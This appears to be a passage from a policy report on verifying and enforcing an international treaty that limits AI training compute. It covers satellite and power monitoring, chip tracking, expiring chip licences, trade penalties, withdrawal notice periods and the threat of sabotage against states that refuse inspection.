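| Chips with licences that expire | The issuer of the licences | Proposed |

Researchers disagree about whether a state's electricity use can be monitored without its consent. Wasil and colleagues count electricity monitoring among the methods that one state can use alone to check on another, because spies could steal data about the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say that it requires help from power companies. Of the three physical methods they examine closely, only satellite observation needs nobody's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten's classification is more useful here, since a government that turns inspectors away can also tell its power company to withhold the data.

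### What satellites can see

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. To remove that much heat, operators use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on small buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American figures showing that 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would therefore give an analyst good reason to look more closely.

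At smaller sizes, the cooling equipment is ordinary. The last two columns of this table use the same speed assumptions as the calculation above.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual for the size of the building | 2.9 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital's or a supermarket's | 29 days | 79 years |
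| 100 | 0.1 MW | Similar to a small shop's or office's | 9.5 months | 790 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW. They admit that this figure rests on one piece of open research, a classifier built by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four buildings are too few to establish a limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images, because heat is hard to mask.

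If the 10 MW figure is roughly right, the MIRI drafts cannot be enforced by satellite. Both drafts require states to declare any cluster above 16 H100s, which is about 1/600 of the size that satellites reliably detect. A site with 1,000 chips would probably go undetected, and it could reach the upper threshold in a month.

Higher limits on training runs would be much easier to check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which cap training runs at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Under a 10^27 FLOP cap, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed it. So a government that wants a treaty it can verify without anyone's consent has a reason to prefer a high limit, even if it would feel safer with a low one.

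Satellite images also show the building but not the work inside it. A data centre that answers questions with an existing model, which both drafts allow, looks much like one that is training a new model. Electricity records help only a little. An analyst can use a steady load of 10 MW to estimate how many chips a building could hold, and therefore the most computation it could have done. But the same load could come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States and an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. A search for sites that use as little as 0.1 MW would include millions of American businesses.

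Combining the two methods should narrow the list, because a building that looks normal may still use an unusual amount of power. This will help less against a government that is hiding a site, since it will try to disguise both the building and its power use.

### Informants and paper trails

Much of what outsiders could learn would come from people and documents. A customs office might notice that a country has imported far more chips than its declared data centres can hold. Banks can flag unusual payments to chip suppliers. An engineer might report a project her government never declared.

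Governments have long paid informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, an American bank, received $83 million, according to Wasil and colleagues. An engineer who exposed a secret state project would take a much greater risk, and her family might still be in the country. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rate informant programmes as almost ready to use but of unclear effectiveness, which depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

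Other states have difficulty checking evidence from intelligence services. A council member that wants to avoid a confrontation can therefore say that it does not believe the evidence. It can justify its doubt by citing the false claims the United States made before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

### Why hidden chips become the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems. The body must ensure that nobody misuses the chips it already monitors, that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and that no large group of existing chips stays hidden. They argue that finding hidden chips is the problem most likely to become unmanageable.

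Their figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI knows much less about where the chips are, as the facilities it has identified house only about 15 per cent of the total.

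The 15 per cent counts only chips in large data centres that Epoch AI could confirm from public sources, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips as well, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of a secret cluster. Probably nobody could hide that many chips in one place, but 10,000 would be only 1 per cent of them. The two think nobody could fully rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a state were actively concealing it.

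The problem grows as developers learn to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over four. The treaty would have to lower its threshold repeatedly to keep the same capability out of reach. The sites where someone could break the rule would become smaller, more numerous and harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

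Lower thresholds also make the other two problems worse, but by less. A camera monitoring a rack of chips works equally well whether the limit is 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, although monitoring costs rise as more sites come under the rules. If the body can track every new chip, the hidden stock cannot grow after the treaty begins, so the body has to search for hidden chips only once, at the start.

Restrictions on research could slow the fall in the computation needed, and both MIRI drafts include them. But research leaves even fewer outward signs than a small data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, some aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

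### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips rather than search for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are getting better at spreading a training run across several sites, so a search for one enormous building could miss it. Another is that very few companies make or sell advanced chips.

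The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments could therefore track nearly every new AI chip, whether or not the buyer's government agreed.

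In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, a record made at the factory follows each chip through testing, packaging and delivery to a monitored building. Governments would normally forbid transfers to anywhere else and halt production at any factory they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today, but they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the ones a refusal creates. If a factory is in a country that rejects the treaty, nobody can halt production there without that country's consent or the use of force.

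After delivery, inspectors can count chips and install cameras to check that none are moved. Alternatively, a chip's response time can be used to estimate its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another machine could then sign replies in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

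The closest thing now in operation is Fleet Intelligence, a tool from the American chip designer Nvidia. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings to Nvidia, and on the company's two newest generations of chips it can also confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, or about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia has given no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company has not disclosed any penalty for noncompliance.

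The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chipmakers to know where their advanced chips are, through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

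These American measures show that tracking is becoming practical, but they serve a different purpose from a treaty. Nvidia's tool supports audits by the US Commerce Department, and no international body receives the data. A verifier can also learn little about how a chip is used from its location. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A chip can therefore be at its recorded location while someone in another country uses it to train a model.

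### Sensors inside the data centre

Checking what chips are doing requires equipment inside the building, which requires the host's permission. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange so that a secure computer can check whether it fits the work the operator declared, and power sensors, which measure how hard the chips are working. States could fit some versions of both to existing chips, but neither is ready for use against a government that wants to defeat it.

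Inspectors could use such readings to keep accounts of a data centre's time. They multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period, then ask the operator to explain how it used them. If too few hours remain unexplained for a banned run, the site passes. The margin for error is small. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 10^24 FLOP takes a single chip about 694,000 hours:

share of one month on 10,000 chips = 694,000 ÷ (10,000 × 720) = 9.6%

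share of one year = 694,000 ÷ (10,000 × 8,760) = 0.8%

An operator could spread a run over the whole year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the year's computation to rule it out. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, they could leave nearly 8 per cent unaccounted for.

To test the operator's explanations, inspectors can choose some of the declared work at random and run it again. If an operator has falsified 5 per cent of its entries and inspectors rerun 50 of them, the chance of catching at least one false entry is:

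1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

This assumes that a false entry always fails when inspectors rerun it. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to pass such a test is an unsolved problem. The reruns also need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak a company's models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, as the If Anyone Builds It draft allows. Groups of, say, 128 chips could then no longer exchange enough data with each other for an efficient joint training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, because the host could otherwise restore the connections, but they would never have to see a company's code.

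In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that physical inspections could start immediately but that the vast majority of other methods needed years of research. They were more optimistic about one device, a secure processor in a tamper-proof case attached to each chip. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually become confident in each other's compliance, but they are writing about thousands of chips working for several months, which fits the 72-day run much better than the three-day one.

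If the host expelled the inspectors, their sensors would stop reporting, and other governments would know within minutes that something had happened. Under the assumptions above, a site with 10,000 chips would then need less than three days to exceed the MIRI limit, so a quick alarm would help only if somebody had already decided how to respond.

### Chips that need a licence

If chips needed a licence to run, the licence's issuer, such as a verification body, could make the host state's cooperation a condition of using them. The issuer signs a digital licence with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and works until the licence expires or the chip has performed a set number of operations. The owner then needs a new licence, which the issuer can withhold if the state has shut out inspectors. An owner may be able to protect a chip from a kill switch, which stops the chip on command,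 by disconnecting it, but a disconnected licensed chip would still stop when its licence ran out.

Licences of this kind are still a proposal. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include them and four include kill switches. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to check its licence before going online.

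A 30-day licence would interrupt the 72-day run twice, but 10,000 chips with a seven-day licence could reach 10^24 FLOP twice before it expired. To prevent even one run of that size, the licence would have to last less than 2.9 days for 10,000 chips and less than seven hours for 100,000. With renewals that frequent, a fault in the issuer's computers could quickly stop banks and hospitals from using their AI systems. Licences therefore suit a treaty with a high limit much better than either MIRI draft, unless other controls slow training.

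They would also take years to cover most computing, because the 20.2 million existing chips were not designed for such a treaty. A state that expected to refuse one day could keep its old chips for as long as they worked.

### Objections to remote shut-off, and shared keys

Few governments would willingly let foreigners shut down their computers. In the summer of 2025, China summoned Nvidia over an American proposal to put tracking functions in exported chips (Taipei Times, 2025). Its objection to tracking suggests that it would object at least as strongly to a mechanism for disabling chips remotely.

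Nvidia objected that a switch that lets the rightful authority disable a chip might also let a hacker do so. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", the company wrote, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia also had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, but the argument does not depend on its motives. An attacker could license a forbidden run by stealing the issuer's key, or shut down a country's AI by blocking the renewals.

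Software experts have said that Nvidia could verify a chip's location without weakening its security, according to Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). This answers the security objection to tracking but does not show that remote shut-off would be safe.

Advocates can also point out that a lock used under a treaty would not be secret, since every member could read the design and look for faults. But according to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to work out how to prove that a finished chip matches the published design and contains nothing else. Until they do, a Chinese engineer could study the plans of an American chip and still not know whether the chip itself matched them or had anything added.

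A third reply is that buyers already depend on foreign suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built with smuggled chips cannot function without continuing support, according to The Next Web (2026). Huang had an interest in playing down smuggling. Even if he was right, a licence would add to that dependence, because a data centre might decline only gradually without support but would stop on a fixed date if its licence were not renewed.

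Baker and colleagues suggest a safeguard against abuse, which is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Cryptographers can divide a signing key among several holders so that no single government can produce a valid signature. With expiring licences, though, signatures keep the chips running, so the holders can enforce the treaty simply by not signing. The number of signatures required then determines how much power a group of refusing states has. If five states hold shares of the key and one set of rules covers all chips, the possibilities are:

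| Signatures needed to renew | Refusers needed to license their own chips | Holders who could stop everyone's chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If two signatures are enough, two refusing states can keep each other's chips running and ignore the body. Requiring all five would prevent this, but any one holder could then demand concessions by threatening not to sign. If three are required, three allies could still keep their own chips running or threaten to withhold approval from the others. This is the problem of the blocking minority again, except that a deadlock would turn off computers instead of postponing an inspection. The treaty could instead let chips keep working unless enough holders voted to stop them, but a refusing state could try to block the stop order from reaching its chips.

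### What a joint refusal would still disable

Suppose the refusing states have large data centres but import all their chips. They expel the inspectors and disconnect the sensors, so the verification body can no longer see what the chips are doing. Satellites can still show the larger sites, though, and the producing states still know how many chips they sold. If the chips need licences and the refusing states don't hold enough of the key to renew them, the chips will stop working within days. Withholding new chips would work more slowly, because it leaves the existing ones running.

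Verification would be much harder if the United States were among the states that refused. It could withhold the location data from Nvidia's tool, and it might refuse to let American companies share their sales records. If it issued the licences, it could renew its own and those of friendly states. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could still report what their companies made. Since every advanced AI chip needs memory and packaging, the verification body could roughly check figures from one stage of production against those from another. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their security, and they might decide that reporting on it was too dangerous.

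China could also escape by making enough advanced chips itself, because other countries' production records would not include them. Distrust of the issuer would encourage states to try this, so the method that works best against reluctant importers could leave fewer states needing to import. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that badly designed tracking rules could erode the trust on which American dominance of the chip industry depends. If buyers moved to suppliers without such controls, the controls would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

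If either power were among the states refusing, the remaining governments would depend mainly on satellites, informants and their own intelligence services. They could pool their findings, as the eleven governments that monitor sanctions on North Korea do, and nobody could veto their reports. Those reports might identify a new building with 10 MW of cooling, but they would probably not show whether the chips inside had been training a forbidden model or running a model for customers.

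## Which penalties and benefits could keep states cooperating?

Outside monitoring reveals little about what chips are doing, so the verification body needs governments to prefer to admit inspectors even when some of their neighbours have stopped doing so. Many penalties weaken when some states refuse, because refusing states will not punish one another. Measures that need only one or two dependable governments should weaken less.

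### Benefits that a state can lose

Scher and colleagues would attract reluctant states with security and computing power for permitted uses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes other offers from the proposals it reviews, including a joint laboratory that pools money and researchers, and a share of AI technology for countries far from the frontier.

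A benefit can keep influencing a state only if somebody can withdraw it. A government can keep chips it has received whatever it does next, but if it rents chips in another country's data centre, the owner can cut off its access the same day. Similarly, a company can stop serving a model over the internet, but nobody can recall one that the state has downloaded. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

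The body could easily withdraw safety advice from a state that refuses its requests, but this would probably be unwise. A government with no inspectors and no help controlling its models endangers everyone, including the states that complied. The body could instead cut that government's computing power and keep sending it safety warnings.

A benefit from a dependable supplier does not shrink as refusals spread. In the earlier ten-state example, each state refused because complying would have left it half a unit worse off than the penalty, so a benefit worth slightly more than half a unit would have kept all ten cooperating. This assumes that the supplier itself does not refuse. If American companies provided the computing power and the United States refused inspection, the benefit might start to reward states for siding with Washington.

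The United States and China would hardly miss rented computing power, so these benefits would mainly influence smaller states. Cutting off a benefit can also leave a state with less reason to cooperate. In November 2002 the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil that North Korea received under the 1994 deal, after Washington accused it of a secret enrichment programme. The next month North Korea expelled the inspectors. It had other motives too, but it no longer risked losing the oil by doing so. A body that withdrew a tenth of a state's computing hours each week would keep some influence for longer.

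### The Montreal Protocol's trade rule

The Montreal Protocol used trade bans to penalize countries that stayed outside it. Its members had to stop importing the restricted chemicals from non-members from 1990, and stop exporting to them from 1993. They later extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing the members that it was obeying the same limits, so the bans targeted countries that kept using the chemicals.

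An outsider could trade in these goods only with other outsiders, and each new member left it with fewer of them. Suppose a country has nine trading partners, each worth 1 unit a year, and obeying the treaty would cost it 2 units. If it joins, it can trade only with members, and if it stays out, only with non-members:

gain from joining = members − non-members − 2

| Partners already in the treaty | Trade if it joins | Trade if it stays out | Gain from joining |
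| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | −7 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

The rule keeps countries out until the treaty has six members and only then leads them to join, so a treaty of this kind has to start large. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only once at least eleven ratifications covered two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

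South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 and is the usual example of a country persuaded by the trade rule. Every UN member has since joined. Countries also had other reasons to join, because chemical companies were developing substitutes, the evidence of damage to the ozone layer was getting stronger, and poorer countries received money for their costs.

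But if four of the nine partners leave together, the country loses 1 unit by staying, so it has a reason to follow them. A trade rule could therefore protect an AI treaty well when one or two states refuse, but speed up its collapse once refusals pass a certain number.

### Would the same rule work with chips?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only states that comply with an international AI agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related plan in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could limit chip sales to outsiders and also stop them from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

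Chips look easier to withhold from refusing states than most goods. Belfield notes that each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But which states take part then matters much more than how many, because states without chip factories can't withhold chips, and one producer among the refusers can supply all the others.

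It would not have to supply many. If chips last about four years, then:

chips that a group can keep running = chips supplied each year × 4

Suppose the refusing states own 200,000 chips, a quarter of which wear out each year. Without new supply, they would still have 10,000 left after 3.8 years. If a producer in the group made 2,500 a year for them, they could keep 10,000 running indefinitely. At the speeds assumed earlier, those 10,000 chips could complete a run at the upper MIRI limit every three days.

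An embargo could still keep the group from growing. The producer would have to make 50,000 chips a year to maintain all 200,000, and more each year to catch up with an expanding frontier. Withholding chips is therefore more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain, which already makes some notable AI chips. If China were among the refusers, an embargo would also bring its factories customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. To prevent new producers, the draft controls chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, even among members, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. That precaution is too late for a country that already has chip factories, as China does.

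### Penalties that rise in steps

Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the United States and China would have to agree on a response to each violation, so a government considering refusal could reasonably expect one of them to protect it. The treaty could instead set penalties in advance and let them take effect unless the council voted to stop them, as the snapback procedure did with sanctions on Iran. The times below are invented.

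| Time since the refusal | Penalty | Who must act | If several states are refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | Loss of vote | The secretariat | Still works |
| 10 days | No new chips | Chip-producing states | Fails if a major producer refuses |
| 20 days | No rented computing power | States that host large data centres | Fails if a major host refuses |
| 60 days | Trade and banking sanctions | All members | Weakens with each refusal |

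The first step, suspending a refusing state's vote, does no harm to the other members, so they have little reason to hesitate. It can also make later decisions easier to pass. If four members of a 15-seat council lose their votes, and the treaty requires a majority of those still entitled to vote, six votes are enough instead of eight. But if seven members refused, five of the original 15 could pass decisions, and the suspended governments would have a fair complaint.

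Imposing penalties in steps also leaves a refusing state with more to lose and gives it time to reverse a decision that a ministry made by mistake. But even the loss of the vote would come after a three-day training run had finished, so the schedule would mainly deter a long refusal of access.

The European Union's experience with budget deficits suggests that it is hard to make penalties automatic. Countries that use the euro agreed to keep deficits below 3 per cent of their economies or face a series of warnings and then fines. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and enough finance ministers sided with them to suspend the procedure. The EU changed the rule in 2011 so that a proposed fine would stand unless a large majority of ministers rejected it. But the European Commission, which proposes the fines, was also reluctant to punish governments, and in 2016 it recommended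 cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal. When governments rewrote the rules in 2024, no country had yet paid a fine for its deficit.

The IAEA has had less trouble with a much smaller penalty. A member that falls two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote, which is why one Board member could not vote on Iran in 2026. Nobody has to accuse the member, because what it owes is recorded in the accounts. An AI treaty could use similar triggers, such as a site that is still closed 24 hours after a request. "Insufficient cooperation" would be a much worse trigger, because somebody would have to judge whether a state had cooperated enough.

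Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This supports penalties, but Downs and colleagues would caution that governments may accept enforcement most readily where they already expect to comply.

Each penalty also needs clear conditions for lifting it, preferably ones that a state can meet in stages, unlike the all-or-nothing condition first set for Syria at the chemical weapons inspectorate. If allowing one inspection restored a state's vote and allowing another restored its chip supply, its government could see what each concession would gain and make it without waiting for the rest of its group.

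### Ways to divide a refusing group

Something like a joint refusal happened under the Montreal Protocol in 1995, when Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland warned together that they might not meet the 1996 deadline for giving up the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The other members replied with a separate decision for each country. The decision on Russia combined the prospect of financial help with limits on where it could sell the chemicals. Russia objected to the limits, but it accepted foreign money to close its factories and stopped producing the chemicals in 2000. The five countries had trouble paying for the change, which made them easier to win over than governments that distrusted the inspectors.

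Separate offers would also make the remaining refusals more informative. In the earlier example of solidarity, 90 violators and 720 innocent states refused, so a refusal meant only an 11 per cent chance of a violation. If offers won back 600 of the innocent states and none of the violators:

chance of a violation after a refusal = 90 ÷ (90 + 120) = 43%

If some states are offered benefits for cooperating, others may threaten to refuse so that they get benefits too. The Montreal Protocol limited this risk with a test that governments could not easily manipulate, giving ten extra years to comply only to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year. An AI treaty could likewise tie help with monitoring costs to national income, so that a rich state could not get this help by pretending to be reluctant.

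Better protection of secrets may matter more than money to governments that fear espionage. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying that it had to protect its technology. Later that year the two sides agreed that inspectors would get a partial view and check the uranium going in and out. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive AI sites to have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. But their agreement would also give the United States and China everything that the technical body learns. A South Korean or French company would have good reason to object to that, even if the inspectors were discreet.

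Lighter checks at sensitive sites could also cause resentment if other states think them unfair, as Scher and colleagues concede. The United States faced this problem in the 1960s, when West Germany and Japan worried that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. The offer excluded military sites, and the agency has inspected few of the eligible plants, but it weakened the argument that only other countries' companies would have to reveal their secrets. An AI verification body could inspect American and Chinese data centres first, which would give states inspected later one less excuse to refuse.

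Regional inspectors may be able to enter sites that a global body cannot. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, long rivals in nuclear technology, set up a joint agency in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Neither country belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. The IAEA inspects alongside them, which reduces the risk that two friendly neighbours will cover for each other. The drawback is that both countries have long declined to sign the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access, and they cite their own agency as one reason they don't need it.

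### Does a notice period deter withdrawal?

A state can also refuse legally by withdrawing from the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 agreements compared in an earlier study. The MIRI drafts require twelve months.

Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a non-member could catch up. In this scenario, a country that never signed the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be free of the limit before that country catches up. Companies plan to build the fastest gigawatt-sized centres in 12 months, but the quickest construction of any frontier data centre so far took around four, so the notice period should be no longer than that. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up,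 Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

The four-month notice period is meant to let members leave in time, and a longer one would suit a treaty meant to hold them. Past withdrawals give little reason to think that even long notice deters a determined government. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which Japan gave in 1934 before leaving at the end of 1936. The United States gave the six months' notice required by the ABM Treaty and left in 2002. North Korea argued in 2003 that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier, and declared itself out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day.

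Notice of withdrawal is better at giving other states time to respond, as North Korea's reversal in 1993 and later ones by South Africa and the Gambia suggest. This helps only if inspectors stay until the notice period ends. If a departing state expelled them on the first day, it could use 10,000 chips to complete about 40 runs at the upper MIRI limit during Finke's four-month notice period.

When several states are nervous, a notice period can even lead them to give notice sooner. Under a twelve-month rule, a member that waits three months after its rival gives notice will remain bound for three months after the rival is free, so each member may give notice immediately as a precaution. The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this because one country's notice released all members on the same date, but this also let a single country end the treaty. A milder rule would let any member leave on the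 same day as the first state to give notice, provided it gave a month's notice.

A state loses more by leaving if it must give something up, such as the large chip clusters that the MIRI drafts would have it remove or disable. Scher and colleagues also mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Enforcement would then not depend on the departing government's goodwill, as it would with a promise to hand over chips. Great powers would probably dislike the arrangement for that reason, and the host country could join the refusal.

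### Sabotage and force as a last resort

Scher and colleagues' draft allows sabotage and military strikes, under certain conditions, when milder measures have failed or there is no time for them. A member needs credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The attacker has to explain its purpose publicly, name its targets and stop when the danger is over. The other members promise not to retaliate. The same rules cover countries that never joined or have left, even though those countries have made no commitments under the agreement.

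Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a similar threat without a treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because a large AI project is easy to damage and any rival would feel threatened by it. To keep the threat stable, they recommend agreeing on clear steps of escalation, making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities.

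Force is an attractive response to a joint refusal because one capable government can disable a data centre alone, whereas sanctions weaken with every state that declines to apply them. A state that expects this may not start a forbidden training run, even when ten others are refusing inspectors. Scher and colleagues put the threat of force in writing because they think a clear warning deters better than a hint.

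It is less certain that anyone would believe the warning. Barnett writes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, which would leave too little deterrence. He answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That may be true of the governments that sign the treaty, but their successors might be less worried, and attacking another country demands a different kind of sacrifice from giving up a training run. If several states refuse together, they have also shown that their governments do not share the fear on which Barnett's answer depends.

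Recent attacks show that data centres are vulnerable. On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that one facility in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later, and that AI data centres tend to be far larger than these, and so easier to hit.

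The attacks also interrupted banking, payment and delivery services across the Gulf. An attacker who wanted to stop only one training run might do similar harm to civilians. The strikes took place in an open war and hit sites that nobody had accused of breaking an AI treaty, so they are better evidence of the damage such attacks cause than of whether threatening them would deter a state.

Such attacks can also become part of a wider exchange of attacks between states. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's Bahrain site again in retaliation for an American attack on an Iranian nuclear project, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). Bahrain had not confirmed the claim. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI lie,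 or how far an attack on an AI site would escalate a conflict.

MAIM has a further weakness when states refuse inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. Expelling inspectors removes much of that view, so a rival might attack a harmless building or overlook a dangerous one.

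Force can drive inspectors out, too, as it did in Iran, and it does not reliably end the targeted programme. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 although the IAEA was inspecting it, and Iraq later built the large secret programme that inspectors discovered ten years after the attack. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, but it let inspectors visit the site only once, in 2008, and then refused to let them return. The Gulf states may also adapt in ways that make verification harder. Hindustan Times reported that Emirati officials had raised the possibility of putting data centres underground, where they would be less visible to satellites.

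### Why force offers little against a nuclear power

A government that is thinking of attacking must compare the danger of the training run with the danger of the attack. Suppose a strike has an even chance of stopping the run, and treat an AI catastrophe and a nuclear war as equally bad. The strike reduces the total danger only if:

chance that the run causes a catastrophe × 0.5 > chance that the strike causes a nuclear war

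If the target has no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed ally, the chance of nuclear war might be 0.1 per cent, and the strike makes sense once the run has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the target is a nuclear power and the chance of war is 5 per cent, that threshold rises to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest why governments that disagree about AI's dangers would also disagree about bombing a data centre in China or the United States. The target can work this out too, so it has less reason to believe the threat.

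A nuclear power can extend its protection from attack to a whole group by promising to defend the other members or by letting them use data centres on its own territory. Attacking only the weaker members would leave the strongest project untouched and confirm the complaint that the rules bind only small countries.

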